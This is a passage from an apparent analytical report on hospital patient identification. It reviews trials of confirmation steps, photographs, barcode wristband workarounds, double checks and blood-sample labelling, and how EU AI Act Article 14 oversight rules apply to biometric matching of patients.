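An obvious objection to these experiments is that participants had little reason to care, since nobody would suffer if they accepted a wrong pair. Carragher and Hancock paid participants £2.50 for a task that took about 18 minutes, and acknowledge that they may have taken it less seriously than professionals would. Mueller and colleagues say that border officers who know the consequences of missing a false document may be less biased towards answering "match", and call for a study of police and border staff.

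Higher stakes would solve only part of the problem. A nurse who fears giving a drug to the wrong patient will probably demand a closer resemblance before she accepts a match. She would then catch more wrong matches, but she would also reject more correct ones. Caring more doesn't by itself make her better at telling two strangers apart. The passport officers in Sydney had a professional duty to match faces correctly, yet they did no better than the public on a standard test.

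The volunteers' task was also easier in some ways than that of hospital staff. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong, or at least told them how accurate it was, while a clerk may have heard only that the new system is very accurate. Sessions were much shorter than a hospital shift, usually well under an hour.

A stronger objection is that hospital staff have evidence other than the face, such as the patient's answers to questions. None of the experiments gave volunteers such evidence, so the results probably underestimate how many errors staff could catch by using it. But a clerk who only compares the patient with the photograph on the screen is doing much the same task as the volunteers, and will probably be misled in the same way.

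AI can also mislead doctors when they make a diagnosis, but the size of that effect is hard to apply to identity checks because the tasks differ. Doctors have years of training in diagnosis, while receptionists have no special skill with unfamiliar faces. A doctor can also compare a suggested diagnosis with symptoms and test results, and revise it if the treatment doesn't work, whereas a receptionist usually makes one decision in a few seconds and moves on to the next patient. But a diagnosis may stay uncertain for weeks, while a patient who can speak can often settle a doubt about identity by answering one question.

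## Hospital trials of clicks, re-entry and photographs

Hospitals have tested confirmation steps on working clinicians, though not for biometric matches. The trials tested them against a more ordinary mistake, in which a doctor orders a drug, scan or blood test in the wrong patient's record. Before the doctor can place the order, the software may ask her to confirm the patient with a click or type in some of the patient's details, or it may show the patient's photograph. Because the trials took place during real work, with its interruptions, they give a better idea than laboratory experiments of how many errors a confirmation step prevents on a ward.

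### Counting the orders that clinicians take back

Wrong-patient orders are hard to count because staff seldom report them. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, which summarises work by the patient-safety researcher Jason Adelman and his team, the estimate based on voluntary reports had been about nine a year at an average hospital. The team instead used the ordering system's log to count retract-and-reorder events, in which a clinician cancels an order within 10 minutes of placing it and then places it for a different patient within the next 10 minutes. For example, a doctor might order an antibiotic for Mr Shah, cancel it four minutes later, and order it for Mr Lewis a minute after that. She probably meant to order it for Mr Lewis the first time.

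Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, tested the measure on 223 of these events. Interviewers phoned the clinicians soon afterwards and found that 170 (76.2 percent) were wrong-patient orders. The researchers then used the measure to estimate that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 wrong-patient orders in 2009. Columbia University puts the rate at 58 per 100,000 orders and says that one in six clinicians made such an error that year.

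Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) explain in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* that these are all near misses, which the clinician corrected before they reached the patient. If the doctor never notices that she has ordered Lewis's antibiotic for Shah, she cancels nothing and the log shows an ordinary order. The measure also misses errors she notices after an hour and errors a pharmacist notices and cancels. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* that nobody knows what share of wrong-patient orders the measure finds.

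The count therefore depends on two things:

near misses counted = wrong-patient orders × chance that the clinician notices in time

A fall in the count usually, but not always, means fewer errors. Suppose clinicians place 100 wrong-patient orders and notice 60 of them, so the count is 60. If a confirmation step prevents 16 errors, clinicians notice about 50 of the remaining 84 and miss about 34. The count would also fall to 50 if the step prevented no errors but made clinicians less likely to look again, because they had just confirmed the patient. Unnoticed errors would then rise from 40 to 50. A photograph might raise the count by helping clinicians notice errors after they place the order.

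Researchers who use the measure generally assume that near misses and harmful errors have the same causes, so that preventing one prevents the other. That assumption is reasonable, but there is little evidence about what makes a clinician notice a mistake. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) reviewed 15 studies and found almost nothing on how clinicians catch their own mistakes. Some doctors said they saw the error when they reviewed the order after signing it.

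### One click, or the patient's initials

Between December 2010 and June 2011, Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to three groups and followed them through 901,776 ordering sessions. When clinicians in one group opened the order screen, an alert showed the patient's name, sex and age, and they had to click once to confirm these details. Clinicians in another group had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before they could open the order screen. The control group ordered as usual.

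| Step before ordering | Odds of a near miss, compared with no step | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Click to confirm the details shown | 16% lower | 2% to 28% lower |
| Type initials, sex and age | 40% lower | 29% to 50% lower |

Columbia University rounds the figure for re-entry to 41 percent. Near misses are rare, so a 40 percent fall in the odds is practically the same as a 40 percent fall in the rate. If unnoticed errors fell in the same proportion, the click would have prevented about 840 of the 5,246 wrong-patient orders in 2009. Re-entry would have prevented about 2,100, leaving more than 3,100.

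With the click, 84 percent of the errors remained, which suggests that clinicians with the wrong record open confirmed it roughly five times in six. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the alert appeared as the order screen opened and could not prevent errors by doctors who turned to another patient's problem halfway through.

Re-entry probably works better than clicking because a clinician can click without reading, while she has to think of a patient to type initials. If she thinks of Lewis while Shah's record is open, the initials she types won't match the record and the software will keep the order screen closed. But if she can copy the initials from elsewhere on the screen, they will match whichever record she has opened. That may be one reason re-entry left 60 percent of the errors in place.

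The causes of these errors help explain why a reminder works. Garrod and colleagues cite one study in which interruptions accounted for more than 80 percent of wrong-patient orders and choosing the wrong line in a list for about 10 percent. In both situations the doctor knows which patient she means but has lost track of whose record is open, so she already knows enough to correct the mistake.

Each check takes only seconds, but clinicians repeat it many times a day. Suppose re-entry takes five seconds and a click takes one, and that 100 in every 100,000 sessions would otherwise contain a near miss. Over 100,000 sessions, re-entry would use 139 hours of clinicians' time and prevent 40 near misses, or about 3.5 hours for each. The click would use 28 hours and prevent 16, or about 1.7 hours for each. The click takes less time per near miss prevented, but more clicking would not bring a hospital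 down to re-entry's lower error rate. Salmasian and colleagues cite a 2015 commentary by Wears that raises the objection that these seconds add up in its title, "'Just a few seconds of your time…' at least 130 million times a year."

### Emergency departments, and whether the effect lasts

Doctors in emergency departments treat several patients at once and place more wrong-patient orders, up to 2 per 1,000 orders by one estimate that Salmasian and colleagues quote. St. Barnabas Hospital in the Bronx introduced re-entry in its emergency department in November 2015 (Lombardi, Gaston-Kim and colleagues, *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*, 2016). Clinicians had to type the patient's initials and year of birth. They could try again once in case they had mistyped, but the system refused the order after a second wrong entry.

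Near misses fell 35 percent, from 6.125 a week to 4 a week over eight weeks. That is close to the result of the randomised trial, but it is weak evidence on its own because the numbers were small and the hospital compared the department with its own past, with no control group working without re-entry at the same time. If the earlier average also covers eight weeks, the counts were 49 before the change and 32 after, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide about 7 times in 100.

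The emergency department's share of all near misses in the health system fell from 37 to 19 percent. The researchers present this as a further success, but the share fell partly because near misses apparently rose by more than half in the other departments, which had not changed anything. If 4 near misses a week made up 19 percent of the total, the other departments had about 17 a week, and the same calculation for the earlier period gives about 10. Re-entry may have held back a rise that would have affected the emergency department too, or the weekly numbers may vary too much for an eight-week comparison to mean anything.

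Garrod and colleagues report that clinicians at St. Barnabas said the prompt made them realise they had the wrong patient before the system rejected their entry. This fits the idea that re-entry works more by making people think of the patient than by having the software compare the initials.

Eight weeks is also too short to show whether staff get used to a check. People who see the same alert many times a day tend to stop paying attention to it, which researchers call alert fatigue. In a 2015 emergency-department study, Green and colleagues tested a confirmation step that clinicians could not dismiss until a delay had passed. Salmasian and colleagues cite that study as a case in which the benefit shrank over time. The delay gives clinicians time to read the name, but after some months they may simply wait for it to end without reading.

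### A photograph in the record

A photograph at the top of the record needs no click and takes no time. In an early study, wrong-patient orders fell from 12 a year to 3 after a hospital added photographs, according to Columbia University's *Evaluating the Impact of Patient Photographs for Preventing Wrong-Patient Errors*. But the study relied on voluntary reports, which miss nearly all of these errors. Two larger studies have since used the retract-and-reorder measure.

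Salmasian and colleagues studied 2.56 million orders placed in the emergency department of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston between July 2017 and June 2019. Clinicians made 133 near misses per 100,000 orders when the record had a photograph and 186 when it did not. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of a near miss were 43 percent lower with a photograph.

Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, examined 3.4 million ordering sessions at three children's hospitals in Atlanta between January 2020 and July 2022. They counted sessions rather than individual orders because a doctor with the wrong record open may place five orders in it, and counting those as five errors would exaggerate the benefit of preventing a single mistake. The Boston study also reported results by session, so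 the two can be compared directly.

| Study | Near misses per 100,000 sessions with a photograph | Without a photograph | Reduction in odds after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salmasian and colleagues, adult emergency department | 310 | 474 | 35% |
| Rzewnicki and colleagues, children in hospital | 16 | 30 | 40% |

The relative reductions are similar even though the error rates without photographs differ about 15-fold. Rzewnicki and colleagues could not explain why their rate was so low. Part of the difference must come from the setting, but clinicians in Atlanta may also have noticed fewer of their mistakes in time.

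Neither study assigned photographs at random. In Boston, the sickest patients were less likely to have a photograph, and clinicians made fewer near misses with them. This hid part of the photographs' benefit, so the adjusted reduction is larger than the raw one. Other differences may have exaggerated the benefit. For example, patients who had visited before were more likely to have a photograph on file, and staff may have known them better.

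The monthly figures from Boston suggest a smaller effect. During the campaign to take more photographs, the share of orders with one rose by 2.16 percentage points a month. If photographs caused the whole gap of 53 near misses per 100,000 orders, the department's overall rate should have fallen each month by about

0.0216 × 53 ≈ 1.1 per 100,000 orders

Salmasian and colleagues report a monthly fall of 0.189, about a sixth of that. They take the decline as evidence that photographs prevent errors, and it does support that view. But unless the published figure has the wrong units, either photographs explain only part of the difference between the groups or something else was increasing errors.

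Patients without photographs may also be the ones who most need them. In Atlanta, near misses were about twice as common in intensive care as in the lowest-risk services, but intensive-care patients were much less likely to have a photograph. Black and Hispanic children were also less likely to have one. The hospitals took no photographs of babies under six months. For newborns, Columbia University describes a different remedy, replacing names such as "Babygirl Jackson" with names that include the mother's first name, such as "Wendysgirl Jackson". Near misses in a 50-bed newborn intensive-care unit fell by 36 percent after the change, but this study also had no concurrent control group.

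Adelman's team then ran a randomised trial, and *A Randomized Controlled Trial Evaluating the Effectiveness of Displaying Patient Photographs* (Adelman, 2024) gives the protocol. According to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah (2018), a trial-listing site that has since updated the entry, the trial ran from November 2021 to October 2023 at Columbia, Weill Cornell and Johns Hopkins, with 10,426 participants. In hospitals that used the Epic record system, clinicians saw no photograph, a photograph in the banner at the top of the record, a photograph in a pop-up that they had to click, or photographs in both places.

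All three displays significantly reduced wrong-patient orders, and the banner worked as well as the pop-up, according to *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety*, an article from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Adelman told the agency that adding the pop-up to the banner reduced errors slightly further, but that the difference was not statistically significant and probably not worth the alert fatigue. The article gives no error rates for the four groups, so it is unclear how many errors the photographs prevented or how large a difference between the banner and the pop-up the trial could have missed.

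The trial considerably strengthens the case for photographs, because random assignment removes the differences between patients that complicate the earlier studies. It is less informative about the click, because every clinician in the Epic hospitals who had to click also saw a photograph. The registration also describes a planned comparison of alerts with and without photographs in hospitals that used another system, Allscripts. That comparison would show what a photograph adds to a click, but AHRQ does not report its result.

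### One open record at a time

If interruptions cause most wrong-patient orders, one remedy is to stop clinicians from having several records open at once. A US safety guide recommended this in 2016. *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues, 2019) tested it in a randomised trial with 3,356 clinicians and almost 4.5 million ordering sessions. Some clinicians could open only one record at a time, and the others up to four.

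The limit made no measurable difference. Near misses occurred in 90.7 of every 100,000 sessions with the limit and 88.0 without it. The confidence interval runs from a 10 percent reduction in the odds to a 20 percent increase, which rules out a benefit close to that of re-entry. The rates in emergency departments were also similar, at 157.8 with the limit and 161.3 without it.

A doctor limited to one record at a time can still switch to another patient's record to answer a question, then forget to switch back. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the limit also led clinicians to get round it by using a colleague's login or giving orders by word of mouth. Experts had supported the limit on good grounds, and only a trial showed that it didn't work. The updated guide no longer recommends it.

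### What carries over to a false biometric match

In these trials, the clinician knew who her patient was and had opened the wrong record by accident. A false match at check-in is different because the system gives staff the wrong record and a reason to trust it. If a clerk accepts Ms Baker's record for Ms Adams, as in the earlier example, the doctor knows the patient only as Ms Baker. When an alert shows Baker's name, the doctor clicks to confirm it. If she has to type initials, she types Baker's, and they agree with the record. Both steps work as designed but miss the error, so Adams still gets Baker's treatment.

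Re-entry could expose the mistake if the doctor asked Adams for her name and typed the answer. The trial didn't require clinicians to ask, and they may often have been at a computer away from the patient. The 40 percent reduction therefore shows the value of recalling a patient the clinician already knows, and can't be used to predict how many false matches re-entry would catch at a check-in desk.

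The click result is more discouraging for hospitals that only ask staff to press "confirm". Clinicians confirmed most of the wrong records even though they had a particular patient in mind. A clerk who has never met the patient doesn't know whose record to expect, so she has even less reason to object.

Photographs are better suited than clicks or re-entry to confirming biometric matches, because a doctor who has the wrong name in mind can still compare the patient with the face in the record. They can also help staff notice other people's mistakes, as they did in the X-ray experiments that Tridandapani and colleagues summarised.

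How much a photograph helps depends on the kind of biometric. When a doctor opens the wrong record by accident, it may belong to anyone on her list, and most of those people look nothing like her patient. After a false face match, the record belongs to someone who looks like the patient, so staff are more likely to accept it. Palm and fingerprint systems don't match people by their faces, so a photograph should be a much stronger check on their errors.

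The photograph must also have been taken before the match. If the clerk accepts Baker's record for Adams and then takes a new photograph, the record will show Adams's face under Baker's name, and everyone who compares the photograph with the patient will think the record is right. A hospital that updates photographs at check-in could keep the old one visible for the rest of the visit.

The retract-and-reorder measure would be almost useless for judging biometric matches. If nobody realises that Adams has Baker's record, nobody cancels an order, and the count of near misses stays the same however many false matches staff accept. Spector and colleagues describe how to build new measures from the same kind of log, with time limits tested by phoning the staff involved. A hospital could use that approach to measure how often staff correct a match soon after accepting it, by counting visits in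 which a clerk accepts a match, closes the record within a few minutes and opens a different one for the same patient. To estimate how many false matches staff never notice, the hospital would have to check a sample of accepted matches against other evidence, such as the patients' identity documents.

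## Wristband scans and double checks on the ward

A nurse can take a drug to the wrong bed even when the doctor's order is in the right record. Hospitals therefore require another identity check at the bedside, usually a scan of the patient's wristband. For some high-risk drugs, a second nurse must also check. Researchers who watched staff do these checks found that the hospital's log can show a completed check when nobody has checked the patient.

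### What the scan is meant to do

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, describe the intended sequence for giving drugs. The nurse scans her badge, collects the drugs and compares their labels with the patient's electronic medication record. She then scans the barcodes on each drug and on the patient's wristband. If the drug and the patient don't match an order, the software warns her. Otherwise she gives the drug and records it. Clinicians don't always scan first, however. *Complexities and capabilities of Scan4Safety in NHS hospitals* (2026) reports that some scanned items only after using them, when a warning could come too late.

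*Scanning medication administration systems* (Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, 2021) concludes that scanning probably reduces medication errors. But much of the evidence is weak because it compares hospitals before and after they introduced scanning, usually at the same time as electronic medication records.

Warning logs give more direct evidence. At four hospitals in the study by Koppel and colleagues, staff apparently changed what they were doing after 23,828 mismatch warnings in the year to May 2007. *Barcode medication administration system use and safety implications* (2025) reports that in September 2020, nurses on four London wards changed what they were doing after 93 of 114 warnings (82 percent) that they had scanned the wrong patient's wristband, but after only 31 of 117 warnings (26 percent) that an order had expired or been discontinued. Nurses evidently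 take wrong-patient warnings seriously, but they get one only if they scan the patient's wristband.

### Scanning a copy of the wristband

Koppel and colleagues studied five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They made 62 structured observations, shadowed 31 nurses, and interviewed nurses, pharmacists and managers. They also attended staff meetings, took part in one hospital's analysis of how its process could fail, and examined a month of logs from four hospitals. They needed to watch staff as well as examine logs because logs record only what staff enter.

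Researchers found 15 types of workaround to barcode scanning, several of which defeat the identity check. Nurses stuck copies of patients' wristband barcodes on carts, doorjambs, clipboards and the scanner, or wore several on a sleeve. A nurse could then scan Mr Lewis's barcode in the corridor, pass the software's check and go to Mr Shah's bed by mistake.

In other workarounds, the patient kept his wristband on but could still get another patient's drug. A nurse carrying drugs for several patients could scan one patient's wristband and then hand him another's tablets. Some nurses left the cart in the corridor and took only the scanner into the room, where they couldn't see the warning on the cart's screen. Others muted the alarm so it wouldn't disturb patients.

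When a scan fails or produces a warning, the nurse can override it by giving a reason. In December 2005, staff at the four hospitals overrode the drug scan for 10.3 percent of 307,698 drug administrations and the patient scan on 4.2 percent of 142,203 occasions. Koppel and colleagues caution that these rates don't measure how often workarounds happen. A nurse who overrides the scan because a wristband is torn may still have checked the patient's identity by asking their name. Scanning a copy of the wristband barcode on the doorjamb is a workaround, but it needs no override and is logged as a success.

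### Why nurses stop scanning

Most overrides happened because something didn't work. Of the 6,035 patient overrides with a usable reason, 3,631 (60 percent) involved a wristband that was missing or unreadable, sometimes because the patient had chewed or soaked it. Another 1,334 involved flat batteries or other equipment failures. Some drug barcodes were unreadable because they were covered by a label reminding staff to scan them.

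*Barcode medication administration technology use in hospital practice* (Mulac, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2021) reports similar problems on two Norwegian wards. Nurses did not scan the wristbands of 20 percent of 213 patients. The scanners were attached to laptops on bulky carts, so nurses often left the cart outside when they had only one or two drugs to give. The laptop battery was low in 13 percent of observations. Some nurses said they were scanning only because someone was watching, so they probably scanned less often when unobserved. Mulac and colleagues also cite a small UK study in which nurses verified every patient, which suggests that frequently skipping the check isn't inevitable.

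The London study covered 613,868 drug administrations on five wards between April 2019 and July 2020. Nurses scanned the patient 89 percent of the time on one urology ward but only 4.6 percent of the time on the acute medical ward, which was the busiest. What this means for safety depends on two things:

chance that scanning stops a wrong-patient dose = chance that the nurse scans the patient × chance that she acts on the warning

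If nurses everywhere acted on 82 percent of wrong-wristband warnings, scanning would stop about 73 percent of wrong-patient errors on the urology ward and 4 percent on the acute ward. The real figures are probably lower, because nurses are most likely to skip the scan when rushed, which may also be when they are most likely to go to the wrong bed.

Both wards belonged to the same hospital trust and used the same record system, so careless individuals are unlikely to explain a nearly 20-fold difference. The researchers link the low rate to workload and the ward's many emergency patients. Telling those nurses to follow the rules would not give them more time or a working scanner. Koppel and colleagues likewise found no malicious workarounds and argue that following the policy should nearly always be easier than getting round it.

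Managers can still raise scanning rates. On another London ward, a senior nurse ran a campaign that recognised the staff who scanned most and discussed the system's problems with them. Patient scanning rose from about 30 to 75 percent. Scan4Safety's *Research shows simple feedback dramatically improves NHS staff engagement with barcode scanning* describes a similar approach, in which weekly feedback raised drug scanning from 15 to 38 percent, though most drugs still went unscanned. Feedback on scanning rates could also backfire, because a nurse can raise her score by scanning a copied wristband.

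The reasons nurses log for not scanning can also mislead managers. "Barcode unreadable" was the first option on the London system's menu and became the most common choice over time, but observers saw nurses dismiss the prompt without trying to scan. Someone would have to observe a drug round to find out why scans were being skipped. If managers relied on the log, they might buy better wristbands when the ward needed more staff.

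### When a second nurse checks

In an independent double check of a drug, two nurses separately identify the patient and work out the dose, then compare answers. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by saying "This is Lewis's morphine, five milligrams" and asking her to agree. Both kinds of check leave two signatures on the chart. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (2026), a systematic review, also notes that a documented double check may not have been independent.

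Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, measured how often each kind happens. Observers in a children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses.

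| What the nurses did when policy required a double check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

An audit of signatures would have shown excellent compliance. Yet for these doses the odds of an error were only 11 percent lower with a double check, a difference chance could easily explain. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher, so a moderate benefit is possible. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether those work better.

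Policy did not require a double check for the other 1,577 doses, but nurses chose to double-check 416. Among all 1,577, the odds of an error were 29 percent lower with a double check (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 46 percent). Nurses who ask for a check may have a particular doubt, and a colleague who knows about it may look harder. But nobody assigned the checks at random, so the nurses or drugs involved may also have differed. The benefit is therefore uncertain, and the checks take a lot of nursing time, at an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

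These figures cover all medication errors, including wrong doses and wrong times, and the published summary doesn't report wrong-patient errors separately. Simulations show in more detail what a second person misses. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* (2019), nurses could have caught 29 errors at the double check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and accepted it. In a Swiss exercise, *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), only 60 percent of participants noticed that the name on the wristband differed from the name in the record, although noticing this required no skill with faces.

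Staff confirmation of a biometric match is much like a primed check, except that software replaces the first nurse. Adding a second clerk who sees the same screen would probably help little, because in the face-matching experiments a colleague's answer swayed people almost as much as a computer's did.

### Wrong blood in the tube

Identity errors are especially dangerous in blood transfusion. Suppose a nurse takes blood from Ms Adams but labels the tube with Ms Baker's details. The laboratory tests the sample correctly and issues blood that suits Adams. Another nurse checks Baker's wristband against the bag, finds that they match, and gives Baker blood that could kill her. The wristband check can't catch the labelling mistake, which laboratories call "wrong blood in tube", because the wristband and the bag both carry Baker's name.

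*Electronic patient identification for sample labeling reduces wrong blood in tube errors* (Kaufman, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) compared 16 hospital sites that identified patients manually to four that used electronic identification, such as wristband scanning, for some or all samples.

| Identification when taking the sample | Errors found | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 in 10,110 | 1 in 3,046 |
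| Electronic | 1 in 35,806 | 1 in 14,606 |

Errors were about 3.5 times less frequent at the electronic sites. The difference is almost fivefold after correcting for repeat samples and for "silent" errors, which the laboratory can't detect because both patients have the same blood group. The gap is too large to be chance, but the comparison wasn't randomised. The electronic result is also based on few errors, since half a million samples would contain only about 14 detected errors at the published rate. Rates varied widely between sites, and the four with scanners may have been more careful in other ways.

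Laboratories can also catch some of these errors by rejecting samples with small labelling mistakes. When Kaufman and colleagues had laboratories test 2,844 samples rejected for labelling errors, 1 in 71 contained the wrong patient's blood, about 140 times the overall rate at the manual sites. A check-in clerk should likewise treat a small discrepancy, such as a birth date that is one digit out, as a possible sign of a bigger mistake.

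Another safeguard is to require a second sample before issuing matched blood. Staff are unlikely to make the same mistake twice if they identify the patient afresh for each sample, but a nurse who fills both tubes on one visit is relying on a single identification.

*Implementing bedside electronic transfusion checks at Barts Health NHS Trust* (2025) describes a system in which the nurse scans the patient's wristband when taking a blood sample, and a portable printer produces the label beside the patient. Before the transfusion, the nurse scans the wristband again and the device compares it with the label on the blood. Barts does not plan to use the devices where patients wear no wristbands, such as when outpatients give samples, but a biometric scan could identify those patients.

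Haemovigilance schemes, which collect national reports of transfusion incidents, record few wrong transfusions. Italy reported 11 in 2023 among more than 2.8 million units, or about 1 in 255,000, according to *Enhancing blood transfusion safety through RFID-based verification and human factors engineering* (2026). The paper attributes 84.6 percent of them to patient identification errors, which can't be an exact share of 11 events but suggests that identification errors caused most of them. It also warns that near misses often go unreported. *Electronic identification systems reduced the number of wrong components transfused* (2019) based the conclusion in its title on reports to SHOT, the UK's national scheme.

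### What a biometric scan would change

A nurse can copy a patient's wristband and leave the copy on a doorjamb, so a wristband scan doesn't guarantee that the patient is present. Weatherford and colleagues point out that a biometric scan guarantees an identity check at the bedside because it requires the patient to be there, and that a medication cart can require a palm scan before it dispenses a drug. A face scan provides this guarantee only if the software can distinguish a live face from a photograph.

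| Failure of the wristband check | Would a biometric scan prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Nurse scans a copy away from the patient | Yes |
| Wristband is missing or unreadable | Yes, if the patient has enrolled |
| Wristband carries another patient's details | Only if the biometric is on file under the right record |
| Nurse scans one patient and gives him another's drug | No |
| Nurse scans after giving the drug | No |
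| Battery is flat or the network is down | No |
| Nurse overrides the result | No |

The third row matters most after a false match at check-in. If face recognition has mistaken Adams for Baker, a second face scan at the bedside will compare Adams with the same stored photograph of Baker and probably repeat the mistake. A palm scan would provide different evidence, but only if Baker enrolled her palm before the mix-up.

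In the logs that Koppel and colleagues examined, removing every override for a missing or unreadable wristband would have cut the patient override rate from 4.2 to about 1.7 percent. But biometric scans would add their own failures. In the New York radiotherapy department, 22 percent of palm-scan attempts failed. A bandaged hand or a sterile drape may make a scan impossible, and a palm scan could wake a sleeping patient just as a wristband scan does.

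Biometric failures are also harder to interpret. When a scanner can't read a torn wristband, it finds no patient at all, whereas a scan of the wrong wristband brings up someone else's identity. The nurse can tell the two problems apart. A biometric comparison can give the same "no match" for a poor image of the right patient and a good image of the wrong one. Suppose a nurse is at the wrong bed in 1 of 10,000 scans, and the system fails to recognise 1 percent of the right patients:

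false warnings = 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

With about 100 false warnings for the one that mattered, even nurses who heed wrong-wristband warnings might start to ignore these.

Hospitals need the override because a patient in an emergency can't wait for a new scanner battery. But a nurse at the wrong bed will also get a "no match", and if the override only requires her to pick a reason from a menu, she can give the drug without asking the patient's name.

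## What law and safety guidance require of the person who confirms

Hospital policy usually decides what a nurse must check before she accepts a match or overrides a failed scan. From December 2027, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will also require two people to confirm certain biometric matches before anyone acts on them. This rule will probably apply when a hospital searches its database for an unconscious patient's face, but not during ordinary check-in. US guidance recommends biometrics but covers how staff should confirm a match in much less detail.

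### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers only AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes amendments up to July 2026, the company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The company can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it.

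The supplier must enable staff who confirm matches to stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives them information or recommendations for a decision. A screen that shows a patient's name above a "confirm" button does this.

The requirement to enable awareness is modest, and a supplier might try to meet it with a training slide. The students in Kent knew that some labels were wrong, yet they accepted about half of the mismatches labelled "same". Article 14 sets no limit on the share of wrong matches staff may accept. But it requires effective oversight proportionate to the risk, so a regulator could argue that a slide is not enough. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on these duties.

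Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. A hospital may not act on the identification until at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule exists because an incorrect match by some systems can have significant consequences for the person, according to Recital 73 in the Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The two people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator, so a nurse who photographs the patient can be one of them.

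The article doesn't define "separately". The word suggests that each person should reach their own judgement, but two nurses could look at the same screen together and each press "confirm". Even if they judged independently, both might only compare the patient's face with the same stored photograph. When nurses in a children's hospital had to double-check a drug, only 1 percent of doses got an independent check, so requiring two people won't necessarily produce two independent checks.

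### Three patients under the definitions

The two-person rule depends on definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A remote biometric identification system identifies people "without their active involvement, typically at a distance" by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Biometric verification is a one-to-one comparison with data the person provided earlier, and the Act excludes it from this high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret these terms with many examples, but the section on remote identification has none from a hospital.

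Suppose a patient states her name, a clerk opens her record, and a palm scanner compares her veins with the template in that record. This is verification, so the two-person rule doesn't apply. One sentence in the draft could cast doubt on this, because it describes verification as using data on the person's own device or card, or in a database that only she can decrypt. Most hospitals probably store templates centrally and hold the key themselves. But Article 3 sets no condition on where the data is stored or who can decrypt it, and the patient is actively involved anyway. According to the draft, palm scanning is also expected to be mostly verification or authentication.

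When a conscious patient looks into a tablet and the system searches every record, it is identifying her, not just verifying a claim. This still isn't remote identification if she takes an active part. The European Commission says people must participate, for example by consciously presenting themselves to a sensor set up for that purpose, and that telling them about the system isn't enough. A patient at a check-in tablet does participate in this way, so the two-person rule doesn't apply to her.

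If the hospital put the camera in the waiting-room ceiling instead, it would probably need two people to confirm each match, even with a notice on the wall. A camera in an entrance corridor is harder to classify. The draft treats people who registered for a face-recognition corridor at a concert or stadium as active participants, although they walk through without stopping. A hospital could argue that enrolled patients who walk through its corridor are active participants too.

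The third patient arrives unconscious and without identification, and a nurse photographs her face to search the whole database. The patient cannot consciously present herself to the camera. In a law-enforcement example, the draft says that using an unconscious person's biometric data does not count as active involvement, and the same reasoning seems to apply in an emergency department. If so, the hospital would need two people to confirm the match.

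The definition says only "typically at a distance", so a system could still fall within it when the nurse is standing beside the patient. The European Commission's *Recital 17* page likewise says that remote systems "typically" observe several people at once, so a search for one patient could still qualify. The recital excludes systems that confirm someone's identity solely to give her access to a service. A supplier could try to rely on that exclusion, but the argument looks weak, because an emergency department will treat the patient whether or not it knows her name, and the purpose of the search is to find the record that will guide her treatment.

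Some patients do not fit clearly into either case. For example, staff might compare an anaesthetised child's face only with the photograph in the record linked to his wristband. This resembles verification, but the Act's exclusion covers systems that confirm a person is who "he or she claims to be", and an anaesthetised child cannot make a claim. Under the draft, a reference database can contain just one person, which adds to the doubt. A patient with severe dementia is also hard to classify if a nurse turns her towards the camera, since she may not be presenting herself consciously.

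| Patient | Records compared | Actively involved? | Does the two-person rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| States her name and scans her palm | One | Yes | No |
| Looks into a tablet at check-in | All | Yes | No |
| Sits under a ceiling camera | All | No | Probably |
| Unconscious, with no known record | All | No | Probably |
| Anaesthetised, with a wristband | One | No | Probably not |
| Severe dementia, turned towards a camera | All | Unclear | Unclear |

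The Act's distinction is mainly meant to protect people from surveillance. Recital 17 justifies excluding verification because it affects fundamental rights much less than systems that may process many people's data without their involvement. The risk of opening the wrong record depends more on how many records the system searches than on whether the patient is awake. Still, a conscious patient can say that the name is wrong, so the rule does cover the patient who most needs other people to check, the unconscious one.

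### Ways around the rule, and what happens in an emergency

A supplier may argue that its system is not high-risk even if it performs remote identification. Article 6(3) exempts systems that meet certain conditions, such as carrying out only a narrow procedural task or preparing for a later human assessment. The Act's examples include detecting duplicates, searching and linking, which all resemble what a patient index does.

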